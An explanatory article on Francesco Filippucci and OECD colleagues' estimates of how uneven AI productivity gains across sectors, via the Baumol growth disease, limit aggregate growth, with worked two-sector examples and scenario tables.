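# Francesco Filippucci on the Baumol effect and the limits to AI-driven growth

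## The question and how the estimates are built

Artificial intelligence speeds up some kinds of work far more than others. A language model can draft a contract, check a set of accounts or write code, but it does little to help lay bricks or get a frail person out of bed. If AI makes law, finance and software much more productive but building and care hardly at all, how much does the whole economy gain? Multiplying each sector's gain by its share of GDP and adding up the results can overstate the total, because the shares change. As legal work and software become cheaper, building and care may come to account for more of what people spend, and growth in the whole economy then depends more heavily on the sectors that improve least.

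Francesco Filippucci is an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where he works on productivity and labour markets. His main co-authors on this question are his OECD colleagues Peter Gal, Matthias Schief and Katharina Laengle.

In April 2024, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues asked in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* whether AI might cause a new form of "Baumol's disease". By November, Filippucci, Gal and Schief had estimated the effect for the United States in *Miracle or Myth?*. A 2025 paper with Laengle extended the estimates to the other G7 economies. The latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), covers 65 American industries.

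### Baumol's argument

The disease is named after William Baumol, who was at Princeton when he published *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967). He divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises year after year and activities where it rises only now and then. He thought the difference came from the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner does not care how many hours went into it, so the manufacturer can keep cutting them. In teaching, the teacher's time is a large part of what the buyer wants, and parents object when classes grow too big.

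Suppose output per hour in factories rises by 2 per cent a year and factory wages rise with it. An hour of factory work then costs 2 per cent more but produces 2 per cent more, so the cost of each product does not change. The local school has to raise pay too, or its teachers will leave for better-paid jobs, but each teacher still teaches the same number of pupils. The cost of a lesson therefore rises by 2 per cent a year, even though the teachers are no less efficient. After 35 years, a lesson costs twice as much relative to factory goods.

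What follows depends on the buyers. They may give up much of the dearer service, as Baumol thought they had with hand-made pottery and the running of stately houses. Or they may go on wanting lessons and factory goods in the old proportions. In that case workers have to move from the factory to the school, and a growing part of the workforce does work whose productivity stands still. For a workforce of constant size, Baumol derived the growth rate of total output in this second case:

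growth rate = r / (1 + Ke^(rt))

Here r is the growth rate of factory productivity, t is time in years, and K is the number of school workers per factory worker at the start. With r at 2 per cent and an even split of workers (K = 1), the economy grows at first by 1 per cent a year. Growth falls to about 0.7 per cent after 35 years and 0.4 per cent after 70, and continues to fall towards zero even though factory productivity still grows by 2 per cent a year.

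The argument contains two distinct claims. The "cost disease" is the rising relative price of the slow-growing service, here the lesson. The "growth disease" is the slowdown of the whole economy as slow-growing sectors gain weight in it. Filippucci and his co-authors take the term "growth disease" from William Nordhaus, who looked for both diseases, among others, in industry data for 1948 to 2001 in *Baumol's Diseases* (2008). Some economists also call the slowdown "cost disease".

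The cost disease can occur without the growth disease. Baumol worked through a case in which buyers cut back on lessons just enough to keep their spending on them a constant share of the total. The price of lessons then rises without limit, but the school's share of the economy never changes, so it slows growth no more than it did at the start. Filippucci and his co-authors use "Baumol effect" to mean the growth disease, which is the aggregate growth an economy loses when sectors with slow productivity growth come to make up more of it.

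### From tasks to sectors

To find out how large that loss could be under AI, one first needs to know how uneven the gains are. Filippucci and his co-authors borrow their method for this from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) built an estimate for the whole American economy from the share of tasks that AI can take on and the average saving on each. They apply the same reasoning sector by sector. The slides that Filippucci, Gal and Schief prepared in 2025 to present *Miracle or Myth?* give the formula:

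sectoral gain = task-level gain × AI exposure × adoption rate

The gain on the left is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. *AI and the Economy* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the relationship as Y = TFP · f(L, K). Output Y can grow because a country has more workers L or more capital K, or because TFP rises and the same workers and machines produce more.

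In their 2025 policy brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues count the whole task-level gain as TFP, arguing that a worker who finishes sooner frees up a computer and office space as well as working hours. Acemoglu counts only the saving on labour, so he multiplies the gain by labour's share of costs, 57 per cent. Dropping that factor makes the result about 75 per cent larger with every other input unchanged. The larger figure is right only if firms find a use for the freed equipment and space.

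Filippucci and his co-authors set the **task-level gain** at 30 per cent for every sector. Their evidence comes from seven experimental or quasi-experimental studies, which Filippucci, Gal and Schief review in the 2026 paper's appendix, *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*. The results range from customer-service agents completing 15 per cent more tasks per hour with an AI assistant to programmers finishing a coding task in 56 per cent less time. The average is 37 per cent, or 31 per cent without the three studies of coding, where the gains tend to be largest and the estimates least precise. The chosen 30 per cent is also close to Acemoglu's 27. The 2025 brief gets the same figure by averaging the three most precise estimates.

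Filippucci and colleagues regard 30 per cent as cautious, partly because some of the studies measure time saved rather than extra output, and a given time saving allows a larger percentage gain in output. A worker who needs 40 per cent less time for each task can do 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 times as many, a gain of 67 per cent. Expressed as extra output, the seven results average about 55 per cent (57 in the appendix), or 41 per cent without coding.

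The age of the evidence also suggests that the 27 per cent task-level gain may be too low. The last of the seven experiments ended in December 2023, and they tested early versions of tools such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects from experiments with successive models that the average task-level gain will reach 175 per cent. Multiplying that by Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent of tasks and the 57 per cent labour share gives a gain of about 20 per cent for the economy over ten years, compared with 3 per cent if the task-level gain is 27 per cent. Both results are too high as forecasts because they don't allow for firms that never adopt AI, but the difference between them shows how much the estimate depends on the task-level gain.

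Researchers, however, tend to run experiments on tasks that suit AI. The 39 per cent gain in the consulting study, for instance, is in the quality of answers on a task that the experimenters chose to be within AI's abilities. An estimate of 30 per cent looks low by now for tasks like that, but it is harder to fault as an average over all the tasks that count as exposed.

**AI exposure** is the share of a sector's tasks that AI could speed up substantially. The ratings come from a 2024 article in *Science* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged whether a language model could make each task in O*NET, an American database of occupations, significantly faster. Filippucci and his colleagues combine these ratings with the mix of occupations in each sector. Baseline exposure covers what a language model can do as it stands, and expanded exposure adds tasks that become feasible once developers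 build further software around the model. Filippucci and his colleagues report that the share rises from about 50 per cent on the baseline measure to 80 per cent on the expanded one in finance, information technology and professional services, and from about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction.

Both versions are based on the language models of 2023. The expanded one assumes better software around those models but no improvement in the models themselves, so a task that was out of reach in 2023 counts as unexposed in a projection that runs into the mid-2030s. The estimates also depend on judgements about how to use the ratings. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) starts from the same article but finds 40 per cent of American labour income exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. Bick, Blandin and colleagues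 (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed a representative sample of American workers about their tasks and found that exposure scores account for only part of the actual use of AI.

The **adoption rate** is the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core business. Occasional use, such as an employee drafting an email with a chatbot, doesn't count. The formula then treats each adopter as using AI in all its exposed tasks. Official surveys using this sort of measure put adoption in 2024 at 5 to 15 per cent of firms, depending on the country. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption will reach 23 per cent in ten years in the low case and 40 per cent in the high case, drawing on how quickly American users took up electricity, computers and the internet. The 2025 brief gives a higher range, from 30 to about 60 per cent by 2034, for the United States and the other leading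 adopters.

The example below combines the three inputs for finance and construction. It uses the rounded ends of the exposure ranges above, so the results are illustrations, not the published estimates for these sectors.

| Sector and case | Task-level gain | AI exposure | Adoption rate | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, low | 30% | 50% | 23% | 3.5% |
| Finance, high | 30% | 80% | 40% | 9.6% |
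| Construction, low | 30% | 10% | 23% | 0.7% |
| Construction, high | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3.6% |

Construction's gain grows fivefold from the low to the high case, while finance's nearly triples. The gap between the two sectors still widens, from about 3 percentage points to 6.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) give a still wider range in their VoxEU column, *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, with ten-year gains of 1 to 2 per cent for manual sectors and 15 to 20 per cent for knowledge-intensive services. With a 30 per cent task-level gain and 80 per cent exposure, a sector reaches 15 per cent only if about 63 per cent of its firms adopt AI. The top of the range probably reflects a scenario in which knowledge-intensive sectors adopt AI faster than the 40 per cent average. That assumption is reasonable because the most exposed sectors are already ahead in adoption.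 The Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity* finds AI use highest in information, finance and professional services and lowest in mining, construction, and accommodation and food.

### From sectors to the whole economy

The simplest way to combine the sectors is the weighted average described at the beginning. Economists justify it with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. He showed that, in an efficient economy, a small productivity gain in one sector raises aggregate TFP by that gain times the sector's weight. Adding these contributions across all sectors, using their initial weights, gives the first-order sum. Acemoglu's economy-wide estimate is a version of this sum.

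The five most exposed sectors make up about a quarter of the American economy. If that quarter gains the 9.6 per cent from the table and the rest gains 3.6 per cent, the first-order sum is 0.25 × 9.6 + 0.75 × 3.6 = 5.1 per cent over ten years, or 0.5 per cent a year. The full calculation also includes what sectors buy from one another. Cheaper software lowers costs in banks and hospitals too, so a sector's weight is its total sales relative to GDP, and the weights add up to more than one.

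The result is still a gain in TFP, whereas public debate is mostly about labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour. Labour productivity rises by more, because higher TFP makes investment more profitable and firms respond by equipping each worker with more capital. Filippucci and colleagues multiply the TFP gain by 1.5 to allow for this, as is standard for the long run. In the textbook growth model the multiplier is 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income, so a share of one third gives 1.5. The 0.5 per cent a year in the example becomes 0.75. *Miracle or Myth?* therefore gives its main estimates both as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year for TFP and as 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. The conversion assumes that the capital stock has fully adjusted. Ten years may be too short for that, in which case the labour productivity figures are somewhat high.

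The fixed weights are a more serious problem. Hulten's theorem is exact for small changes, but the weights can change over a decade of uneven growth. If the exposed quarter of the economy becomes so much cheaper that its share of GDP falls to 20 per cent by the end of the decade, its average share over the period is about 22.5 per cent, and the aggregate gain is 4.95 per cent instead of 5.1. The loss is small because productivity gains do not differ much between the two groups of sectors. If the exposed sectors doubled their productivity while the rest stood still, the same change in weights would reduce the aggregate gain by a tenth.

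Filippucci and his co-authors expect this drift because sectors with above-average productivity growth have tended to shrink as a share of GDP. The *Miracle or Myth?* slides therefore treat the first-order sum as a ceiling on the aggregate gain, although the gain can exceed it if buyers respond to lower prices so strongly that the cheaper sector gains share. To work out which way the shares move, and how far, Filippucci and his co-authors replace the fixed weights with a model of the whole economy, adapted from work by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi, in which prices, spending and the allocation of workers and capital adjust to the sectoral gains.

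## When uneven gains slow the whole economy

The model behind the projections has dozens of sectors that buy from one another, which makes it hard to see why any one sector's share of GDP rises or falls. In the appendix to their 2026 paper, Filippucci and colleagues work through a smaller version that they can solve by hand. It has a single input, which they call labour, and no sector buys anything from another. Each sector's output y is its productivity A multiplied by its workforce L:

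y_j = A_j × L_j

Buyers value the mix of products according to a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. If we leave out a term for productivity common to all sectors, total output is

Y = (Σ α_j^(1/σ) · y_j^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weights α_j reflect how much buyers want each product. The elasticity σ measures how readily they switch between products. When one product becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, they buy about σ per cent more of it relative to the other. In this formula, Baumol's two cases are σ = 0, where buyers insist on lessons and factory goods in fixed proportions, and σ = 1, where they keep their spending shares constant.

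Suppose the economy consists of two sectors, law and care, that start out equal in size and productivity. AI then doubles what a lawyer can do in an hour but does not change what a care worker can do. If people can change jobs freely, an hour of work has to earn the same in both sectors, so the price of a legal document halves relative to an hour of care. How law's share of spending changes depends on σ.

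At σ = 1, buyers take twice as much law relative to care at half the relative price. Law keeps its 50 per cent of spending, and there is no Baumol effect. At σ = 0.5 they take only 1.4 times as much, so law's share falls to 41 per cent and care, which has not improved, gains weight. At σ = 2 they take four times as much. Law's share then rises to 67 per cent and the economy grows faster than it would with constant shares, a Baumol effect in reverse. In general, when workers can move, the ratio of the fast sector's value-added share to the slow sector's is

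(A_j / A_k)^(σ−1)

where j is the fast sector and k the slow one. With σ below 1 the exponent is negative, and the fast sector loses share as its lead grows.

The work that AI speeds up most may have a σ below 1. In *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief suggest that demand for legal services and accounting may respond especially little to price. A firm needs one set of audited accounts a year and won't order a second because the price has halved.

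### Why keeping workers in place makes it worse

In the usual account of the growth disease, which goes back to Baumol, growth slows because workers move into the sector where productivity grows slowly. Economists at the OECD and the European Commission measure this by splitting labour productivity growth into two parts. The within-industry effect is the sum of each sector's own productivity growth, weighted by its initial share of value added. The reallocation effect comes from workers moving between sectors, and it tends to be negative in historical data.

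Filippucci and colleagues set aside the part of the reallocation effect that comes from workers moving between sectors with different levels of productivity, sometimes called the Denison effect. In a competitive economy this part should be zero, because a sector with high output per worker usually has more machinery or more skilled staff, and a newcomer would not produce more just by joining it. They focus on movement between sectors whose productivity grows at different rates.

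In the model, preventing workers from moving makes the Baumol effect larger, so a government could not raise growth this way even though the movement subtracts from it. Making lawyers stay lawyers might seem to remove the negative term and keep the within-industry gains, but the economy would not grow faster because people could not change jobs.

The two-part split goes wrong because it values all output at the old prices. If lawyers draft twice as many contracts, each contract still counts for as much as it did when contracts were scarce. Following a 2004 paper by Jianmin Tang and Weimin Wang, Filippucci and colleagues add a term for changes in relative prices, the valuation effect:

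aggregate growth = Σ s_j · (ΔLP_j / LP_j) + Σ Δw_j · (LP_j′ / LP) + Σ w_j′ · Δp_j · (LP_j′ / LP)

The sums are, in order, the within-industry, reallocation and valuation effects. LP is labour productivity, s_j is sector j's initial share of value added, w_j is its share of employment, and p_j is its price relative to the general price level. All starting prices are set to 1. A prime marks a value at the end of the period.

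The figures below apply the formula to law and care with σ = 0.1, which means that buyers barely respond to prices. They are illustrative calculations from the appendix's equations, in percentage points of aggregate growth.

| | Within-industry | Reallocation | Valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers can move | 50 | −15 | −1 | 34 |
| Workers cannot move | 50 | 0 | −42 | 8 |

With the valuation column included, the economy grows by 34 per cent if workers can move and by only 8 per cent if they cannot. Leaving that column out would make keeping workers in place look like the better policy, by 50 per cent to 35.

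When workers can move, about 30 per cent of the lawyers leave for care. The remaining lawyers still produce 40 per cent more legal work than before, and the gain in law also raises care output by 30 per cent, although no care worker has become more productive. When workers cannot move, legal output doubles and care output does not rise. Buyers have little use for the extra legal work and will take it only if its price falls steeply. At σ = 0.1, the price of legal work relative to care has to fall to 1/1,024 of its earlier level. Despite its doubled output, law then makes up 0.2 per cent of the economy, compared with 35 per cent when workers can move.

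No real profession would carry on at full strength through a price fall like that, so the case in which nobody moves is best read as a limit. The direction of the result does not depend on such an extreme elasticity, however. If workers stay where they are, relative output rises in line with relative productivity, and the relative price must fall by enough to sell it all, which means to (A_k/A_j)^(1/σ). Multiplying price by quantity gives the ratio of the two sectors' shares:

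(A_j / A_k)^((σ−1)/σ)

The exponent has an extra σ in its denominator compared with the exponent in the ratio for mobile workers. This doubles the exponent at σ = 0.5 and multiplies it by ten at σ = 0.1.

The proof in the appendix compares the two ratios for any starting levels of productivity. Dividing the ratio without movement by the ratio with movement leaves the fast sector's relative productivity gain raised to the power −(1−σ)²/σ. The square makes this exponent negative for every σ except 1, so the fast sector ends up with a smaller share if workers cannot move. This is true even when σ is above 1, where workers would like to move into law and preventing them wastes part of the opportunity.

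A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion about total output. If workers choose to leave law for care in a competitive market, buyers must value what they produce in care more than the legal work they would otherwise have done. Forcing them to stay can therefore only reduce the value of what the economy produces. This argument relies on competitive prices. If a monopoly or a badly designed subsidy distorts wages, people may move to jobs where their work is worth less, and restricting movement could then help. But the result can hold even with imperfect competition. Filippucci and colleagues cite work by Berthold Herrendorf and Ákos Valentinyi (2022) in which a shift towards less productive sectors still raises aggregate productivity under those conditions.

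### How the loss grows with the gap

Doubling productivity in one sector and leaving the other unchanged illustrates the mechanism clearly, but the gains are far more uneven than most AI forecasts predict. Gains of 15 per cent in one sector and 2 per cent in the other are closer to the ten-year projections for knowledge-intensive and manual work. The table shows the growth of total output for both pairs of gains, again calculated from the appendix's formulas for two sectors of equal initial size.

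| Elasticity of substitution | Gains of 15% and 2%, workers can move | Gains of 15% and 2%, workers cannot move | Gains of 100% and 0%, workers can move | Gains of 100% and 0%, workers cannot move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 8.5% | 8.4% | 50% | 46% |
| σ = 1 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 41% | 41% |
| σ = 0.5 | 8.2% | 8.1% | 37% | 33% |
| σ = 0.1 | 8.1% | 6.6% | 34% | 8% |

The row for σ = 1 is the benchmark because the sectors' shares stay constant there. Its 41 per cent is below 50, the simple average of 100 and 0, only because growth compounds. A sector that doubles in ten years grows by about 7 per cent a year. With a constant weight of one half, it adds 3.5 per cent a year to the total, which compounds to 41 per cent over the decade. So 9 of the 42 points in the valuation column of the earlier table would arise without any growth disease, and the disease accounts for the other 33.

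With gains of 15 and 2 per cent, the Baumol effect is small in most of the table. At σ = 0.5, it lowers total growth over the decade by 0.1 percentage points if workers can move and 0.2 if they cannot. When demand is very inelastic (σ = 0.1), the loss is still only 0.2 points if workers can move, but it rises to 1.7 points, or about 0.16 points a year, if they cannot.

When one sector doubles and the other does not grow, the same elasticities produce losses many times larger. For moderate gaps between the sectors' gains, the loss rises roughly with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap about quadruples the loss. If the gains of 15 and 2 per cent were repeated in a second decade, output after twenty years would be 17.3 per cent higher at σ = 1, but 11.0 per cent higher at σ = 0.1 with immobile workers. The loss would have grown from 1.7 points after the first decade to 6.3 after the second.

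A drag that is negligible over ten years could therefore matter over thirty if AI keeps improving the same sectors and not the others. But over twenty or thirty years, many lawyers retire and school-leavers choose other careers, so the workforce can shift substantially without anyone changing profession. If workers can move between sectors, the twenty-year loss is only 0.8 points.

Letting workers move between sectors raises the limit on growth but doesn't remove it. Suppose σ = 0.1 and law becomes infinitely productive while care doesn't change. If workers can move, nearly all of them end up in care, and total output settles at a little more than twice its starting level. If they can't, output never rises by more than about 8 per cent, and doubling law's productivity is enough to achieve almost all of that gain. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones described this kind of constraint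 in 2019, writing that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Filippucci and colleagues quote that line when presenting their own estimates.

Filippucci and colleagues' main conclusion about the size of the Baumol effect also depends on the size of the gap. The abstract for their January 2026 conference talk, in the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026), describes the effect as small if elasticities in consumption are close to one or factors can move freely. In the published abstract, they require only a "sufficiently large" elasticity. Either condition is enough for gains as modest as the ones they project, but free movement alone is not enough when gains are much more uneven. In the doubling example, when σ is 0.1, output grows by 34 per cent instead of 41 even if factors move freely.

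### What the full model adds

The full model, which Filippucci and his co-authors adapt from one that Baqaee and Farhi published in 2019, also includes what sectors buy from one another. As their 2025 slides describe it, each sector combines its own labour and capital, treated as one factor, with purchases from other sectors. The elasticity θ governs how easily a sector can replace its own labour and capital with purchases, and ε governs how easily it can switch between purchases, for instance from outside legal advice to software. Final buyers choose among all the sectors' products with the same elasticity σ as in the small model. Filippucci and his co-authors set the weights on these inputs and products to match observed value-added shares and input-output tables, which record what every sector buys from every other. They take standard elasticity values from the literature and also run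 an illustrative scenario in which σ is very low.

The model splits the aggregate gain into the direct effect of each sector's own productivity gain, an input-output multiplier from cheaper inputs, and the Baumol effect. The first two make up the first-order sum.

The links between sectors also mean that the growth disease can arise in more than one way. Firms, rather than households, buy much of the legal and computing work, so demand for it depends on θ and ε as well as σ. A bank that needs a fixed amount of legal advice for each loan will not buy much more of it when the price falls, however flexible its customers are. As in the small model, the fastest-growing sectors in the more detailed simulations lose more of their value-added share when labour and capital cannot move.

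This version still describes a closed economy. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to 76 economies and include international trade as well as price adjustment and the movement of factors between sectors. Trade can ease the shortage of demand for a single country. If British clients do not want twice as much legal work, British firms can try to sell some of it abroad. But foreign firms adopt AI too, which lowers the world price. Part of the benefit goes to countries that import the cheaper services, so Filippucci and colleagues measure the outcome in real income per person, which takes account of import and export prices. A country that exports AI-intensive services but adopts AI slowly can lose customers to faster competitors, although its households and firms still gain from cheaper imports.

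### Retraining, capital markets and broad adoption

The loss is larger when labour and capital cannot move easily between sectors and when AI's gains are uneven. In their 2025 policy brief, Filippucci and colleagues therefore call for retraining programmes and well-functioning capital markets to make that movement easier. When demand is inelastic, labour and capital move away from the sectors that AI improves most, so a programme that retrains paralegals as care workers or electricians would fit the model better than one that teaches everybody to write software. Similarly, capital markets would need to finance new clinics and building firms even when investors might prefer to put more money into sectors with very fast productivity growth.

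How much this could add to growth depends on where an economy falls in the table. With gains of 15 and 2 per cent and σ = 0.5, complete freedom of movement adds 0.1 percentage points to output over ten years, which would hardly pay for a large retraining programme. With gains of 100 per cent and zero and σ = 0.1, it adds 26 points. The model also assumes that workers move at no cost and that a former lawyer is as good at care work as anyone already doing it. Real retraining takes time and money, and some people will never be as productive in the new job as they were in the old one, so these figures are upper bounds on what retraining could achieve. A government may still want such programmes to help people whose profession is shrinking.

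The case for broader adoption is stronger because it both raises total growth and narrows the gap between sectors. In the slides, the authors recommend investment in skills and digital infrastructure, better access to data, and support for the safe and productive use of AI across a wide range of tasks. The two-sector formulas show roughly how much breadth matters if we return to gains of 15 per cent in the fast sector and 2 per cent in the slow one, then add 5 percentage points to either. At σ = 1, the choice of sector makes little difference, as total growth rises from 8.3 per cent to 10.6 if the fast sector gets the extra points and to 10.9 if the slow one does. At σ = 0.1 with immobile workers, growth rises from 6.6 per cent to 7.6 if the fast sector gets them and to 10.3 if the slow one does. Under those conditions, an improvement in care or building raises total growth by almost four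 times as much as an equal improvement in law.

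## What the mechanism does to the projected ranges

*Miracle or Myth?* runs the full model under five sets of assumptions. Two keep the Baumol effect small, and three include what Filippucci and colleagues call adjustment frictions: very inelastic demand, and labour and capital that cannot move between sectors.

| Scenario | Task-level gain | AI exposure | Adoption rate | Demand and factor reallocation | Annual TFP gain and Baumol effect |
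|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Low adoption | 30% | Baseline | 23% | σ near 1, free movement | 0.25 points; almost no loss |
| 2. High adoption, expanded capabilities | 30% | Expanded | 40% | σ near 1, free movement | 0.6 points; almost no loss |
| 3. As 2, with uneven gains and frictions | 30% | Expanded | 40% on average, higher in knowledge-intensive sectors | σ very low, no movement | Between 0.25 and 0.6 points; some loss |
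| 4. Very large, concentrated gains | 100% in the three most exposed sectors, 14% elsewhere | Baseline | 40% | σ very low, no movement | A third of the gain lost |
| 5. AI with robotics | 30% | Expanded, plus physical tasks | 40% | σ very low, no movement | More than 0.6 points; no loss |

The headline range for the United States comes from the main scenarios, 1 to 3, in which AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth. Labour productivity in OECD countries has grown by only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year in recent decades, as Filippucci and colleagues point out, so even the middle of the range would be a large improvement.

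Both ends of the range come from scenarios in which hardly any Baumol effect can arise, so the width of the range reflects adoption and exposure. Raising adoption from 23 to 40 per cent would lift the gain from 0.25 to about 0.43 points, and the wider set of exposed tasks would lift it further to 0.6. The result with frictions falls between the two ends.

### Three changes at once

Scenario 3 differs from scenario 2 in three assumptions, so the difference between their results does not measure the Baumol effect alone. In scenario 3, knowledge-intensive sectors adopt AI faster than others, demand becomes very inelastic, and labour and capital stay where they are. Faster adoption in the knowledge-intensive sectors raises the total, because those sectors also have the most tasks that AI can speed up. The difference between the scenarios therefore understates the loss from the other two changes.

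Filippucci and colleagues also ran the model with different combinations of frictions. In their projections, the Baumol effect stays small if σ is large enough or movement is free, so a large loss requires both a low σ and restricted movement.

The two-sector formulas show roughly how the three changes combine. Suppose knowledge-intensive services make up a quarter of the economy and 80 per cent of their tasks are exposed to AI. In the rest of the economy, 40 per cent of tasks are exposed, which is more than in construction because the rest includes schools, shops and hospitals. If 40 per cent of firms in both groups adopt AI, TFP rises by 9.6 per cent in knowledge-intensive services and 4.8 per cent elsewhere. If adoption is instead 70 per cent in knowledge-intensive services and 30 per cent elsewhere, average adoption is still 40 per cent, but the gains become 16.8 and 3.6 per cent.

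| Adoption | Elasticity of substitution | Factor reallocation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | σ = 1 | Free | 6.0% |
| Uneven | σ = 1 | Free | 6.8% |
| Uneven | σ = 1 | None | 6.8% |
| Uneven | σ = 0.1 | Free | 6.6% |
| Uneven | σ = 0.1 | None | 5.7% |

Going from the top row to the bottom one, as scenario 3 does, lowers the total by only 0.3 percentage points. The Baumol effect is the 1.1-point difference between 6.8 and 5.7, which is about a sixth of the gain, or roughly 0.1 points a year. Immobility does not reduce the total at σ = 1, and inelastic demand reduces it only a little when factors can move, as Filippucci and colleagues report. σ = 0.1 is an illustrative value for a "very low" elasticity, and the loss would shrink quickly at somewhat higher values. At σ = 0.5, with no factor movement, the total is 6.6 per cent.

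The same difficulty affects comparisons between countries. According to the Japanese economics blogger himaginary (2025), in *奇跡か伝説か*, the working paper finds that with high adoption, Japan's gain is fairly close to those of the United States, Germany, Britain and Canada, but it falls the most when frictions and uneven gains are included. That fall combines all three changes, so Japan does not necessarily have the largest Baumol effect.

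### Concentrated gains and robots

Scenario 4 is meant to resemble the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s, when TFP in the leading industries rose by several hundred per cent in a decade. In their published summary, Filippucci and colleagues quantify the loss only for this scenario, putting it at a third of the aggregate gain.

The slides and *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* describe the scenario differently, however. In the slides, 100 per cent is the task-level gain in the three most exposed sectors. With about half of their tasks exposed and 40 per cent of their firms adopting AI, those sectors' TFP rises by 20 per cent. In the paper, 100 per cent is the growth of TFP itself in the four most exposed sectors.

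A loss of about a third is possible whether the sectoral gains are small or large. Assume again that the exposed sectors are a quarter of the economy and that no one moves between sectors. If the exposed sectors gain 20 per cent and the rest gain about 2 per cent, the loss is about a third at σ = 0.1. If they gain 100 per cent and the rest gain 14 per cent, the loss is about a third at σ = 0.2. But the total gain over ten years is about 4 per cent in the first case and 21 per cent in the second. The fraction lost is therefore more informative than a total inferred from the scenario's description.

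Scenario 5 has the same frictions as scenarios 3 and 4 but no Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues extend AI exposure to physical work, using the share of a sector's occupations that rank in the top third for routine manual tasks. Farms, building sites and warehouses then gain along with banks and software firms. When all sectors gain at a similar rate, relative prices hardly change, so buyers have no reason to shift their spending or workers to move. Inelastic demand and the difficulty of changing jobs therefore don't matter.

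The 30 per cent gain on physical tasks has much weaker support than the gain on office work, because none of the seven experiments behind that figure involved a robot. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci and colleagues leave robotics out because they are unsure whether progress in generative AI will soon lead to breakthroughs there, and how large the gains would be.

### Why the later ranges are higher

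The published ranges rose after November 2024. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, published in the *International Productivity Monitor*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) collected their own and related estimates for the United States. The G7 paper followed later that year, and the trade paper and the paper on 65 American industries came out in 2026.

| Publication | Economies | Measure | Annual gain in percentage points |
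|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, November 2024 | United States | TFP | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Journal article, spring 2025 | United States | TFP | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| G7 paper, 2025 | Most exposed G7 countries | Labour productivity | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Trade paper, March 2026 | OECD countries | Real income per person | 0.03 to 1.2 |
| Industry paper, May 2026 | United States | TFP | Up to 0.9 |

The rows differ in what they count, which countries they cover and the assumed speed of AI adoption by firms, so the differences between these ranges do not measure the Baumol effect. For example, the 2026 figure in the last row is 0.9 points of TFP growth, whereas the 0.9 points at the top of the 2024 headline range are labour productivity growth. With the usual multiplier of 1.5, the 2026 figure corresponds to about 1.35 points of labour productivity growth.

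Most of the increase probably comes from faster adoption. In the 2024 paper, the low adoption rate of 23 per cent follows the path of electricity, and the high rate of 40 per cent follows that of computers and the internet. For the G7 paper, Filippucci and colleagues added a fast path based on mobile phones, which reached about 60 per cent in ten years. If 40 per cent adoption gives 0.6 points of TFP growth and no other input changes, 60 per cent gives about 0.9.

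The later papers also fit an S-shaped curve to each country's adoption, with a ceiling of 80 per cent of firms:

adoption after t years = 80 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here k is the speed of adoption, which is the same for every country on a given path, and m is the year in which a country reaches 40 per cent. Countries that start later follow the same curve with a delay. In Filippucci and colleagues' example of the fast path, American adoption rises by 57 percentage points in ten years from about 6 per cent in 2024, while Chilean adoption rises by 28 points from about 1 per cent. The gap between them grows from 5 points to 34, although Chile would eventually catch up.

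Those figures imply a k of about 0.38, so adoption at first grows by a little over 40 per cent a year. Official surveys in the United States and the European Union recorded growth of about 50 per cent between 2024 and 2025, so firms have at least kept up with the fast path so far. Filippucci and colleagues still treat the medium path as their central case, because they expect firms will have to invest heavily in data, skills and reorganisation before AI becomes part of their core business.

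### Whether the G7 figures include a loss

In the G7 projections, AI raises annual labour productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points with slow adoption and baseline exposure. With expanded exposure, the gain is 0.5 to 1 point under medium adoption and 0.8 to 1.3 points under fast adoption. The United States and Britain are at the upper end because finance, computing and professional services make up nearly a quarter of their economies. Those sectors make up about 15 per cent of the economy in Italy and Japan, where adoption is also slower and the gains are 0.2 to 0.8 points.

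None of the three versions includes frictions. In their 2025 policy brief, Filippucci and colleagues describe the projections as the product of task-level gains, exposure and adoption, and do not mention a deduction for changing sector shares.

The size of the American figure also suggests that the G7 paper made no such deduction. Scenario 2 of the 2024 paper has almost no Baumol effect. Scaling its estimate from 40 to 60 per cent adoption and applying the multiplier gives 1.35 points, close to the G7 paper's 1.3. A loss of a sixth, as in the example with both frictions, would have reduced the figure to about 1.1. The G7 ranges are therefore best read as gains before any substantial Baumol effect. The brief mentions the risk of a loss only in its policy advice and does not estimate it.

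### A change of emphasis

In 2024 Filippucci and colleagues presented the Baumol effect as a serious possible limit on growth. In their blog post on the working paper, they warned that demand for knowledge-intensive services could become saturated. The 2025 journal article still listed Baumol effects among the risks of AI, along with market concentration and collusion between pricing algorithms.

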